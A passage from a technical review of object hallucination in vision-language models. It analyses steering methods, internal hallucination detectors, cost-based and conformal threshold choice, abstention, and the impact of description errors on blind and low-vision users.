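The rates below, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, follow from the published accuracy and F1.

| Split | Version | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unsteered | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.76 |
| Random | VPFC | 81.7% | 2.1% | 2.94 |
| Popular | Unsteered | 75.8% | 6.2% | 2.24 |
| Popular | VPFC | 83.1% | 7.9% | 2.37 |
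| Adversarial | Unsteered | 76.2% | 9.0% | 2.05 |
| Adversarial | VPFC | 78.0% | 6.4% | 2.29 |

On the random split, VPFC found more of the present objects at the same false-alarm rate, and on the adversarial split it reduced both misses and false alarms. Moving a threshold cannot produce either result, regardless of how wide the curves are. When Si and colleagues strengthened the high-attention regions instead of the square, accuracy on the adversarial split fell below the unsteered model's. This suggests that the gain came from how tightly the attention clustered.

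However, VPFC's hit rate varies from 78% to 83% across the three splits, when it should be the same on all of them because they share their questions about present objects. The unsteered rate is about 76% on all three. For captions, VPFC lowered CHAIR-s from 50.2% to 46.8%, but Si and colleagues do not report recall. VPFC's results are promising evidence of better discrimination on yes/no questions, but they need replication.

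### Information the model does not act on

Distinguishing real objects from fabricated ones more accurately requires better evidence. That evidence can come from outside the model, as when Mañas and colleagues halved CHAIR-i at equal recall with w = 0.25. It could also come from inside the model, if its activations separate real objects from fabricated ones better than its output does. Researchers test this by building detectors that use internal signals to classify each object word in a caption as real or fabricated.

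*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five such detectors on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. It also tested a very simple baseline that ignores the image and scores each object by how late it appears in the caption. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for four of the paper's models.

| Model | Probability of the word | Position of the word | Best internal detector |
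|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.722 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.665 | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.654 | 0.722 | 0.802 |

Position did almost as well as the best detector on the two older models, but the best detector did clearly better than position on the newer ones. Each newer model had a different best detector.

Some detectors mostly measured an object's position in the caption. Chen and colleagues recalculated an object's score after deleting the sentences before it, and again after replacing those sentences with neutral text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the scores of two attention-based detectors. Those two also worked almost as well when the model received a blank grey image with the original caption. When a prompt told the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects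 first, their performance fell to near chance.

Steering with such a detector would mainly remove whatever came late in a caption, which amounts to cutting captions short. An older detector, RepProbing, also transferred badly. Its performance fell by 32.4% when it moved from POPE questions to free descriptions, according to *VIB-Probe* (2026).

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) explains why attention can mislead. When LLaVA-1.5-7B writes captions, it attends more to the image, on average, when naming real objects than when naming fabricated ones. But attention to the image declines as a caption grows, and fabrications tend to come late. At most individual positions, fabricated objects come with as much attention to the image as real ones, or more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its parts. Repetition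 also skews the averages, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention largely disappears.

Their detector, HaloProbe, keeps these shortcuts apart from the other evidence. One network estimates f, the probability that an object is real, from attention in individual heads and from the model's confidence. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and fabricated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so it cannot succeed by learning those alone. A second network estimates g, the probability that the object is real given only position and repetition. The detector combines them:

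p = f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals are unfavourable, with f = 0.3. An object mentioned early and repeatedly might have g = 0.95, which gives p = 0.89, while one mentioned late and just once might have g = 0.5, which gives p = 0.3. The formula is Bayes' rule, with g as the base rate.

HaloProbe's AUC is 0.935, against 0.817 for position and repetition alone. When Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the test data by position, the internal network still reached 0.877, so the activations contain information about fabrication beyond a word's position. They are less reliable when the usual pattern reverses. Accuracy was only 62.3%, where chance is 50%, on fabrications early in captions and real objects late in them.

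Zohrabi and colleagues used the detector to improve captions in two ways. In one, a separate language model deleted the objects HaloProbe flagged. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 51.6% to 17.6%, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 75%. Deleting fabricated objects must have raised precision, so the unchanged F1 means that recall fell, although Zohrabi and colleagues present it as a sign that the captions stayed useful. If precision equals 1 − CHAIR-i, recall fell by about five points, and it fell further if captions repeat real objects more than fabricated ones. When the detector did not use position and repetition, the same editing lowered CHAIR-s only to 37.4%.

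In the other, HaloProbe chose among five candidate continuations every 20 tokens. CHAIR-s fell from 52.0% to 25.2%, and F1 rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. Leaving out position and repetition made little difference here (CHAIR-s was 29.2%), as expected, since the candidates are all at the same point in the caption. This result is stronger evidence that the internal signals can improve captions, because the method can replace a doubtful object with a real one.

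Captions seem to leave more information unused than yes/no questions do. The probe that Bendre and colleagues trained on POPE was only slightly more sensitive than the model's own answers. In a caption, a word's probability depends both on whether the object is there and on whether the word fits the sentence, so it is a poor measure of the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that combining all their detectors with position raised the AUC on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.83 to 0.89. Word probabilities also helped, although they were weak on their own.

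### Suppressing a circuit

A detector finds information but does not show that the information affects the answer. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five models that cause fabrications. They hid the image behind random noise, restored the original activations of one component at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original. They called the components with more effect on correct answers the "grounding pathway" and those with more effect on fabrications the "hallucination pathway". They then scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway.

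The table shows their results on 400 held-out questions from POPE's adversarial split. The hit rates are calculated assuming that half the questions are about objects that are present. For InternVL3-8B, this gives 92%, the same as the recall they report.

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2% → 87.2% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.5% → 88.5% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |
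| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 84.8% → 84.6% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.4% → 86.4% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0% → 87.8% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |

Liu and colleagues describe steering as cutting hallucination by up to 76% with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy barely changed because steering added roughly one omission for each fabrication it removed. On Llama-3.2-Vision, it removed about 28 fabrications and added about 29 omissions.

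Part of the reason may be how they found the pathway. They compared cases where the model wrongly said yes to an absent object with cases where it correctly said no. That comparison can't distinguish a component that favours fabrication from one that favours saying yes in general. Their tests on AMBER have the same problem, because the correct answer to every question is no, so a model that always said no would get a perfect score.

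The choice of components mattered, since scaling down the same number of random components slightly raised the false-alarm rate on all three models where Liu and colleagues tried it. But a pathway that controls the criterion would also pass this test.

Whether Llama-3.2-Vision also gained sensitivity depends on the shape of its ROC curve. If the evidence curves have equal widths, raising the unsteered model's threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 4.4% would leave a hit rate of 64%, ten points below the steered model's. With a z-ROC slope of 0.75, the hit rate would be 72%, a gap of only two points.

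### Current frontier models

Researchers have tested steering almost entirely on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot change the activations of closed frontier models, so their evidence about these models comes from ordinary benchmarks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That would make sense if the image evidence were weak to begin with, but it does not rule out a bad threshold. The 73% partly reflects the choice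 of questions, since each family of four started from a question that at least one model had already failed.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise finds large gaps in basic perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, there were 62% of counting questions that none of the eight models answered correctly in any of the three runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities, but the best score by any model on reading text in images was still 45.3%.

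*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) comes closest to counting omissions. It classifies 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. In 21% of them the model missed a decisive visual cue, and in 20% it misidentified an object, a person or someone's role. A misidentification can be both a fabrication and an omission, since the model asserts the wrong thing and leaves out the right one. None of these results includes both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the same objects, so they do not show whether frontier models are too cautious or too ready to report objects.

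### A test that can tell the difference

Existing yes/no benchmarks are enough to test whether a steering method improves discrimination, as long as the evaluator saves the model's scores as well as its answers.

1. Run the unsteered model and save the yes logit minus the no logit for every question, using the tokens the model actually produces. Add a range of constants to these margins, and record the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each. This constant-shift control traces everything that a change in caution alone could achieve.
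2. Run the steered model at several strengths, in both directions, and save the same margins.
3. Compare hit rates at false-alarm rates fixed in advance, such as 2%, 5% and 10%.
4. Repeat the steering with several random directions of the same length. For a method that scales components, use the same number of random components.
5. Choose the strength on one set of images and report the results on another.

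Steering has improved discrimination if the steered curve lies above the constant-shift curve, and has damaged the evidence if it lies below. This comparison would resolve the Llama-3.2-Vision case without having to guess the slope.

The constant-shift control tests whether a method does better than a change of threshold, and Bendre and colleagues needed it to show that contrastive decoding did not. The random-direction control tests whether the choice of direction matters at all. The FearCaut-Qwen study used only one random direction, which is too few.

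Liu and colleagues provide a good example of why steering strength needs to be tested at a range of values and on held-out data. They also steered InternVL3-8B by adding vectors to 96 attention heads and reported the counts on a selection set with 50 present and 50 absent objects.

| Strength | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 49 | 37 |
| +10 | 49 | 18 |
| 0 | 47 | 10 |
| −10 | 47 | 5 |
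| −15 | 45 | 3 |
| −20 | 39 | 3 |

The small selection set made the tradeoff between false alarms and hits look much better than it was. On that set, steering at a strength of −10 seemed to halve the false alarms without losing any hits, and steering at −15 removed seven false alarms and lost only two hits. On the 400 held-out questions, steering at −15 lowered the false-alarm rate by 11 points and accuracy by one point, which implies that the hit rate fell by about 13 points.

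Even 400 questions are too few to detect small effects. If 200 of them are about objects that are present, a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with one point for the 1,500 such questions in a full POPE split.

For captions, the evaluator can plot object recall against the number of fabricated objects per caption. The constant-shift control would be to subtract a constant from the logits of all object words. Cutting the unsteered captions at different lengths would show how much of the gain comes from shorter captions. If the method uses an internal detector, the test also needs a version that scores objects only by their position in the caption, and a prompt that changes the order in which the model describes them.

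## Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

Even when a steering method moves a model to a better ROC curve, someone still has to choose where on that curve to operate. That choice depends on how much harm each type of error does in the intended use and how often the objects in question are present, neither of which a benchmark can supply.

### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose a fabrication costs C_F, an omission costs C_O and correct answers cost nothing. The model has some evidence x about an object, such as the difference between its yes and no logits. Asserting the object is a mistake only if the object is absent, so the expected cost of asserting is P(absent | x) × C_F. The expected cost of denying is P(present | x) × C_O. Asserting is therefore cheaper when

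P(present | x) / P(absent | x) > C_F / C_O

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio, P(x | present) / P(x | absent), times the odds before anyone looked at the image, P(present) / P(absent). Moving those prior odds to the right gives the rule: assert the object when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [C_F / C_O]

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives a more general version in which correct answers also have value. C_F is then the value of correctly denying an absent object minus the value of asserting it, and C_O is the value of correctly asserting a present object minus the value of denying it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that it is easy to assign costs that are economically incoherent. Measuring all four outcomes against the same baseline is one safeguard.

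β is the same number as W in Fox's proof, which Tanner presented without fixing its value. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Lowering the threshold adds both hits and false alarms, and it stops being worthwhile once each extra percentage point of false alarms brings fewer than β extra points of hits.

If the two evidence curves have equal widths, β converts directly into a criterion. Put zero at the midpoint between the curves, so that their means are at +d′/2 and −d′/2. For evidence at position y, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

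½(y + d′/2)² − ½(y − d′/2)² = d′ × y

The threshold belongs where this equals ln β, so

c = ln β / d′

ln β is the sum of a base-rate term and a cost term, so the two can reinforce or cancel each other. Landy's example is airport baggage screening. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict criterion for flagging a bag, but missing one would be a disaster, which favors a lenient criterion. People are poor at finding the best criterion when base rates are far from even.

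### A worked example

Suppose a model with d′ = 2 answers 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, and the object is present in 10% of them, so the odds against presence are 9 to 1. If a fabrication and an omission cost the same, β is 9 and c is ln 9 / 2, or about 1.10. If an omission costs ten times as much as a fabrication, β is 0.9 and c is about −0.05. The last two columns of the table give the total costs, counting each fabrication as 1.

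| Criterion c | Omissions (of 100 present) | Fabrications (of 900 absent) | Cost if errors cost the same | Cost if an omission costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.10 | 54 | 16 | 70 | 555 |
| 0 | 16 | 143 | 159 | 301 |
| −0.05 | 15 | 155 | 169 | 301 |

When fabrications and omissions are weighted equally, the best criterion misses more than half of the objects present, because finding more would add more than one fabrication per extra hit. If only 1% of the objects are present, the best criterion rises to 2.30. The model then finds one of the ten present objects and makes 9.5 errors on average, barely fewer than the ten it would make by always saying no. For rare objects, a model that almost always says no is therefore the right choice unless omissions are weighted considerably more heavily than fabrications.

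When the evidence is weaker, the optimal criterion c is more extreme, because d′ is in the denominator of its formula. With d′ = 1, a 10% base rate, and fabrications and omissions weighted equally, c is 2.20 and the model reports fewer than 5% of the objects that are present.

The cost estimates need not be exact. In this example, misjudging the cost ratio by a factor of two would move c by 0.35, to 0.75 or 1.45. If the costs were actually equal, that would produce 76 or 74 errors instead of 70. The total cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a rough estimate is much better than none.

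### Why a benchmark threshold fails on rare objects

On POPE, half of the objects are present. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is zero, and a developer who tuned the model's threshold for accuracy on POPE would end up close to that. In a setting where 10% of the objects are present, this threshold produces 159 errors per 1,000 questions, compared with 70 at a better threshold. It also reduces the share of the model's assertions that are true from 74% to 37%.

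The share of present items in a test depends on how its makers chose the items. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models accept false claims about where a photograph was taken, gives this as a reason not to use raw accuracy. Zhou notes that on a benchmark with many unsafe buildings, a liberal criterion can raise recall, accuracy and F1 even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

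Zhou's counts show that the value of steering depends heavily on the share of buildings that are unsafe. In the test sample, 37 of the 65 buildings were unsafe. Adding the fear direction found 18 more of them but added ten false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an unsafe building is more than 0.56 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 100 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the same rates per unsafe and per safe building would yield 49 more unsafe buildings found and 321 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of earthquake damage, but the benchmark result does not establish it.

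One correction is to weight the benchmark's answers. To turn a test with 50% present objects into one with 10%, count each answer about a present object as 0.2 of an answer and each answer about an absent object as 1.8. The developer then picks the threshold with the lowest weighted cost. This method does not assume a particular shape for the evidence curves, whereas the formula for c fails when their widths differ. The likelihood-ratio rule still holds when the widths differ. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a study of decisions about tinnitus treatment, uses the rule with such curves.

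If the model's yes-minus-no margin were an accurate log-odds for a balanced test, subtracting ln 9 (about 2.20) from every margin would have the same effect. Raw margins are rarely that accurate, so this would require calibrating them on labelled examples first.

Weighting corrects only the proportions of present and absent objects. It assumes that present objects are as easy to recognise in deployment as in the benchmark, and that absent ones are as easy to mistake for present. The drop in d′ from POPE's random split to its adversarial split shows that this assumption can fail badly.

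Stating the base rate in the prompt is not a reliable substitute, because the models in *Represented but misread* mostly responded to it too weakly or too strongly. Rewording the instruction also changed how strongly some of the post-trained models responded.

### Choosing the balance in a caption

For captions, the same reasoning can use measured counts instead of curves. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* reports CHAIR-i and recall on MSCOCO at five values of w, the weight that favours avoiding fabrication over covering more objects. Let R be the number of objects mentioned out of every 100 annotated and q the share of mentions that are false. The number omitted is 100 − R, and the number fabricated is

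R × q / (1 − q)

At w = 0.25, for example, recall is 81.56% and CHAIR-i is 7.67%. For every 100 annotated objects, the captions omit 18.4 and fabricate 6.8 (81.56 × 0.0767 / 0.9233).

| Setting | Fabricated per 100 annotated objects | Omitted per 100 annotated objects | Best if one fabrication costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 27.2 | 14.8 | fewer than 0.18 omissions |
| w = 0.25 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 0.18 to 1.25 omissions |
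| w = 0.5 | 4.4 | 21.4 | 1.25 to 3.0 omissions |
| w = 0.75 | 3.8 | 23.2 | 3.0 to 3.4 omissions |
| w = 1 | 3.6 | 24.0 | more than 3.4 omissions |
| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 18.7 | never best |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring settings. Going from w = 0.25 to 0.5 removes 2.34 fabrications and adds 2.93 omissions, so it is worthwhile if a fabrication is more than 2.93 / 2.34 = 1.25 times as bad as an omission. Greedy decoding is never best because w = 0.25 makes fewer errors of both kinds.

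The number of errors per caption is the count multiplied by the number of annotated objects in the image, divided by 100. An image with three annotated objects would have about 0.2 fabrications and 0.55 omissions at w = 0.25. The number of objects cancels out of the cost ratios. No separate base rate is needed either, because the counts already reflect how often objects appear in MSCOCO photographs.

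Some wrong choices of w raise the total cost far more than others. If fabrications and omissions count equally, using w = 0 instead of 0.25 raises the total cost by two thirds. If a fabrication counts as much as five omissions, using w = 0.5 instead of the best setting, w = 1, raises it by only 4%.

The number of fabrications is the least certain part of the calculation. The formula assumes that each object counts once per caption, but CHAIR-i usually counts repeated mentions. In Zheng and colleagues' results for the same model, the gap between CHAIR-i and precision implies about twice as many fabrications per real object as CHAIR-i alone suggests. If that factor applied at every w, the four boundaries would fall to about 0.09, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.6. If a fabrication and an omission are equally bad, the best setting would be w = 0.5 rather than 0.25.

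The boundary between w = 0.75 and w = 1 is also statistically weak. With about three annotated objects per photograph, the two settings differ by about 35 fabrications across all 5,000 captions, roughly as much as independent runs would differ by chance. The calculation also gives every object the same cost and covers only MSCOCO's 80 object types.

Repeating the calculation with the AMBER results moves the first three boundaries to about 0.07, 1.8 and 4.4. These are rougher because AMBER averages CHAIR-i over captions. A user who considers one fabrication as bad as 1.5 omissions should choose w = 0.5 on MSCOCO and w = 0.25 on AMBER. On AMBER, w = 1 is rarely the best choice, because it lowers coverage by 4.3 points compared with w = 0.75 and removes almost no additional fabricated objects.

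Mañas and colleagues looked for the setting that reduces hallucination the most without lowering recall below that of greedy decoding. They name about 0.25 as best on MSCOCO and 1.0 on AMBER. They limit omissions and minimize fabrications within that limit, rather than weighing the two errors by their costs and base rates.

### Capping one error

When people can't agree on how many fabrications are as bad as one omission, the developer can set a maximum for one error rate and make the other as low as possible. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the two statisticians who proved that the best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. The maximum error rate determines the threshold, so the developer doesn't need costs or base rates to choose it.

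Suppose the model with d′ = 2 may assert at most 5% of absent objects. Its criterion must then be at least 0.645, where β is 3.6 and the model finds 64% of the objects that are present. If half the objects are present, the developer is in effect treating a fabrication as 3.6 times as bad as an omission. If 10% are present, the same cap implies that an omission is 2.5 times as bad as a fabrication. Calculating this ratio is a good way to check a cap that someone chose because it was a round number.

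Capping the false-alarm rate is also different from capping the share of assertions that are false, which is what readers of captions usually notice. If that share must stay below 5%, the same model could find 54% of present objects at a 50% base rate but only 11% at a 10% base rate.

There may be no threshold that keeps both error rates within set limits. For example, limiting false alarms to 5% and omissions to 10% requires a d′ of at least 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.93. A model with a lower d′ can meet both limits only with better evidence or a way to pass doubtful cases to someone else.

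### Guaranteeing the cap

A threshold that keeps omissions at exactly 10% on a set of test images may exceed 10% on new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple way to build in a margin. Let λ be a setting that makes the model more willing to assert, such as a number added to every yes logit. For each of n labelled images, the developer calculates a loss between 0 and 1, here the share of present objects that the model denies, and averages it over the images. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

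[n / (n + 1)] × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the cap. With 200 images and a cap of 10%, the average loss on those images must be at most 9.55%. With 1,000 images, 9.91% is enough. With fewer than nine images, no setting can qualify.

The extra term accounts for the next image by assigning it the worst possible loss. If the average over all n + 1 images stays below α with that loss, it also stays below α with the next image's real loss. If the next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is therefore at most α.

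Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on MSCOCO with an ordinary image classifier and a 10% cap on missed object types. They calibrated on 4,000 images and checked the result on 1,000 others. Across 1,000 random splits, the classifier missed an average of 9.96% of object types, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points.

The guarantee requires that the loss has an upper limit, that the loss never rises as λ increases, and that the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that shuffling the images together would not change their joint probabilities, as when all of them are random draws from the same source. Because several questions can be about the same image, the calibration set should treat the image, not the question, as the unit.

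Adding a constant to the yes logit meets the last condition for omissions because it can only turn a no into a yes. Other combinations do not meet the condition. Suppose a caption mentions a toilet and a toothbrush, which are in the image, and a sink, which is not. One third of the mentioned objects are fabricated. If a stricter threshold removes the toothbrush first, the fabricated share rises to half. Changing the steering strength can also fail the condition. In *Revis*, fabrication fell and then rose again as the strength increased.

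If the loss can rise again as the setting increases, the basic method can miss its cap by almost any amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any higher one. This keeps the guarantee but helps only if the original loss is nearly monotone. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to several parameters at once, but the guarantees are looser when the selection method is unstable. For a choice among m fixed settings using n images, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the risk can exceed the cap by an amount on the order of √(ln m / n). For five steering strengths, this expression is 0.06 with 500 images and 0.02 with 5,000, so a sweep over strengths needs many more images than a simple threshold does.

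Exchangeability is the condition most likely to fail in use, because cameras, seasons and users change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) identifies this requirement as the main limitation of the original method. If the developer knows how the mix of images has changed, weights like the 0.2 and 1.8 above can restore the guarantee. Otherwise the cap becomes looser as the new images differ more from the old ones. Even when the cap holds, it limits only the average, so the model can do much worse on dark photographs if it does better on bright ones.

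### What a cap on fabrications costs

In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) capped the share of false claims among those that vision-language models assert. They scored each claim by how much its probability under LLaVA-1.5-7B fell when a black image replaced the real one, and kept only claims that scored above a threshold. On 1,440 claims that an object was present, half of them true, they had to abstain on 82% to meet a 5% cap.

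The filter kept 18% of the claims, and 5% of those were false, so it kept about a third of the true claims. The overall share is lower because about half the claims were false, and even a perfect filter would have rejected those.

The score accounts for much of the remaining loss. In Yin and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B ordinarily answered yes to 39% of the questions on POPE's random split, and fewer than 3% of those answers were false. On the same split, the filter used by Xu and colleagues kept only 28% of claims under a looser error cap of 10%. When the score is weak, the filter must remove more claims to meet its guarantee, so the choice of score determines how many claims remain.

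A system can meet a cap on fabrications alone by making no claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), which also filters claims about images, defines the risk as zero when no claims remain. Anyone who caps fabrications should therefore report how many true claims remain after filtering.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set separate caps on fabrication and omission in medical summaries, a text-only task. Their system leaves the summary unchanged, but flags sentences that may be unsupported and highlights source passages that the summary may have left out. With both caps at 15%, average errors on new documents were within the caps on all five datasets. However, the system left much of the checking to reviewers. It flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and, on the three datasets with the longest documents, highlighted 62% to 72% of the source.

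### Abstention and hedged wording

Passing a case to a person is a third response alongside asserting and denying. Let C_A be the cost of abstaining, such as the time someone needs to check the image, and let p be the probability that the object is present given the evidence. Asserting costs (1 − p) × C_F on average and denying costs p × C_O. The cheapest policy has two thresholds:

- assert if p > 1 − C_A / C_F
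- deny if p < C_A / C_O
- abstain in between

Abstaining has the lowest expected cost over some range of probabilities only if C_A is less than C_F × C_O / (C_F + C_O). If both errors cost 1, abstention must cost less than 0.5, because a coin flip has an expected cost of 0.5.

If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error in the earlier example (d′ = 2, a 10% base rate and equal costs for the two errors), the model should assert that the content is present when the probability of that is above 80%, deny it when the probability is below 20%, and abstain in between. These probabilities correspond to 1.79 and 0.41 on the evidence scale, on either side of the single threshold of 1.10 that applies without abstention.

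| Policy | Omissions | Fabrications | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 54 | 16 | 0 | 70 |
| Two thresholds | 28 | 2 | 121 | 54 |

Both errors become less common, and someone has to check 121 images per 1,000, of which 51 contain the object. Steering towards an "Unanswerable" option, as in *Dr. No*, changes how often the model abstains but does not set the two boundaries separately.

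The model can also recheck the image when a claim's score falls in the middle range. Xu and colleagues ran the model on five enlarged crops of the image for each borderline claim and kept the highest score. With a guaranteed 10% cap on false claims, this raised the share of claims the model could assert from 23% to 32%. At a 5% cap, it lowered the share from 14% to 6%, because searching over many bands and thresholds required a stricter statistical correction. In captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote, where 20.6% of the sampled claims were false, rechecking raised the share asserted under a 10% cap from 24% to 34%.

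A model has no obvious way to abstain in a caption, since leaving an object out looks the same as not having seen it. Hedged wording, such as "there may be a sink", can serve as a way to abstain. Let a be the cost of a hedge when the object is present and b its cost when the object is absent, with 0 < a < C_O and 0 < b < C_F. To minimize expected cost, as before, the model should assert the object when the odds of presence exceed (C_F − b) / a and leave it out when they are below b / (C_O − a). If both errors cost 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the model should hedge when the probability of presence is between 27% and 78%.

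More grades of wording, such as "probably" and "possibly", can divide this range into narrower bands, but they help only if the words match the frequencies. Readers will be misled if the objects that a model introduces with "probably" are present only 40% of the time. They also learn nothing from a hedge that is attached to every object. To tune hedges, a developer needs a measure that accounts for them. CHAIR matches only object words, so it counts "there may be a sink" as a full fabrication when the image has no sink.

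### A procedure for one deployment

The first step is to take a random sample of images from the place where the system will work and have two people label the objects that matter. With a 10% base rate, a sample of 1,000 images estimates that rate to within about two percentage points. This is precise enough, because a true rate of 8% or 12% would change the best criterion in the example only to 1.22 or 1.00. But the sample contains only about 100 present objects, so the hit rate has a standard error of five points. Adding 300 images known to contain the object halves that error, as long as the calculation weights present and absent objects back to their real proportions.

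The next step is to run the constant-shift test described earlier on these images, with the unsteered model at several thresholds and the steered model at several strengths. For captions, this involves counting each fabricated and each omitted object once and recording the totals at every setting.

The next step is to calculate the cost of each setting and put a confidence interval on the difference between the leading ones by resampling whole images. If the interval includes zero, the simpler or faster setting is preferable. A measured rate of zero is still uncertain. Zhou's unsteered model raised no false alarms on 28 buildings, but an exact binomial calculation puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 10%. If a rate is capped, its upper limit should be below the cap, not just the measured rate.

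If several methods are available, Bedi and colleagues suggest calibrating each one locally to the same risk level and deploying the one that leaves reviewers the least work. For image descriptions, the equivalent is to set each method to the same level of fabrication and choose the one with the fewest omissions. In either case, the final choice should be checked on images that were not used to make it.

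After launch, the share of yes answers is the easiest thing to monitor because it needs no labels. In the example with equal costs, it should be about 6%. A rise to 11% could mean that the objects have become twice as common or that the criterion has fallen from 1.10 to about 0.66, and fresh labels are needed to determine which. The labelled sample has to include images where the model said no, because checking only the yes answers would reveal fabrications but miss all omissions.

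The threshold needs recalibrating whenever the model, prompt, decoding settings or steering method changes, because the same threshold can allow a different share of false claims on new scores. When Xu and colleagues added the enlarged crops but kept the threshold from the original scores, the share of false claims exceeded the cap in all 300 random splits.

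## What each error costs in practice

The threshold formula requires a cost for each error, and the best evidence for it comes from the people who use a model's output. After an earthquake, missing an unsafe building is plainly worse than inspecting a safe one. Which error is worse is less obvious when a model describes images for blind people, drafts radiology reports or writes captions to train other models.

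### Descriptions for blind and low-vision people

People who can't see an image have little to check a description against. In an American Foundation for the Blind survey reported in *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), 21% of 290 blind and low-vision users said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", which was absurd enough to notice. Another would have made serious errors on a tax form without a human check. Respondents could report only the mistakes they had discovered, so the true share is probably higher.

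In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) had 12 blind and low-vision people photograph 15 household products twice each. An app named each product, correctly 76% of the time, and the participants were asked to judge whether the name was right. Although they could handle the packages, they caught only about half of the wrong names. They rejected about 4% of the correct ones. If a wrong name is the signal, these averages give a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of about +0.9, which means participants could often tell right names from wrong ones but were reluctant to call a name wrong. They checked less in everyday use, and for 9 of the 20 combinations of participant and app, the participant never verified the output.

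When people can't check a description by touch, they judge it by whether it makes sense. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) watched six blind Twitter users read captions after warning them that some would be wrong. One caption described a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking on stage as a man doing a skateboard trick. The tweet mentioned people who think "our best days are behind us", and one participant made sense of the caption by supposing that the skateboarder was old. Many fabrications are more plausible, such as a nonexistent sink in a bathroom, which a reader has no reason to doubt.

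Comparing several descriptions of an image helps people spot unreliable claims. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Each person saw three images with one description, three with nine descriptions from three models, and three with a combined version showing where the nine agreed and disagreed.

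| What participants flagged | One description | Nine descriptions | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims, flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant remarks | 1 | 15 | 14 |

These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. But with the combined version, correct flags rose fivefold, while mistaken flags rose less than threefold.

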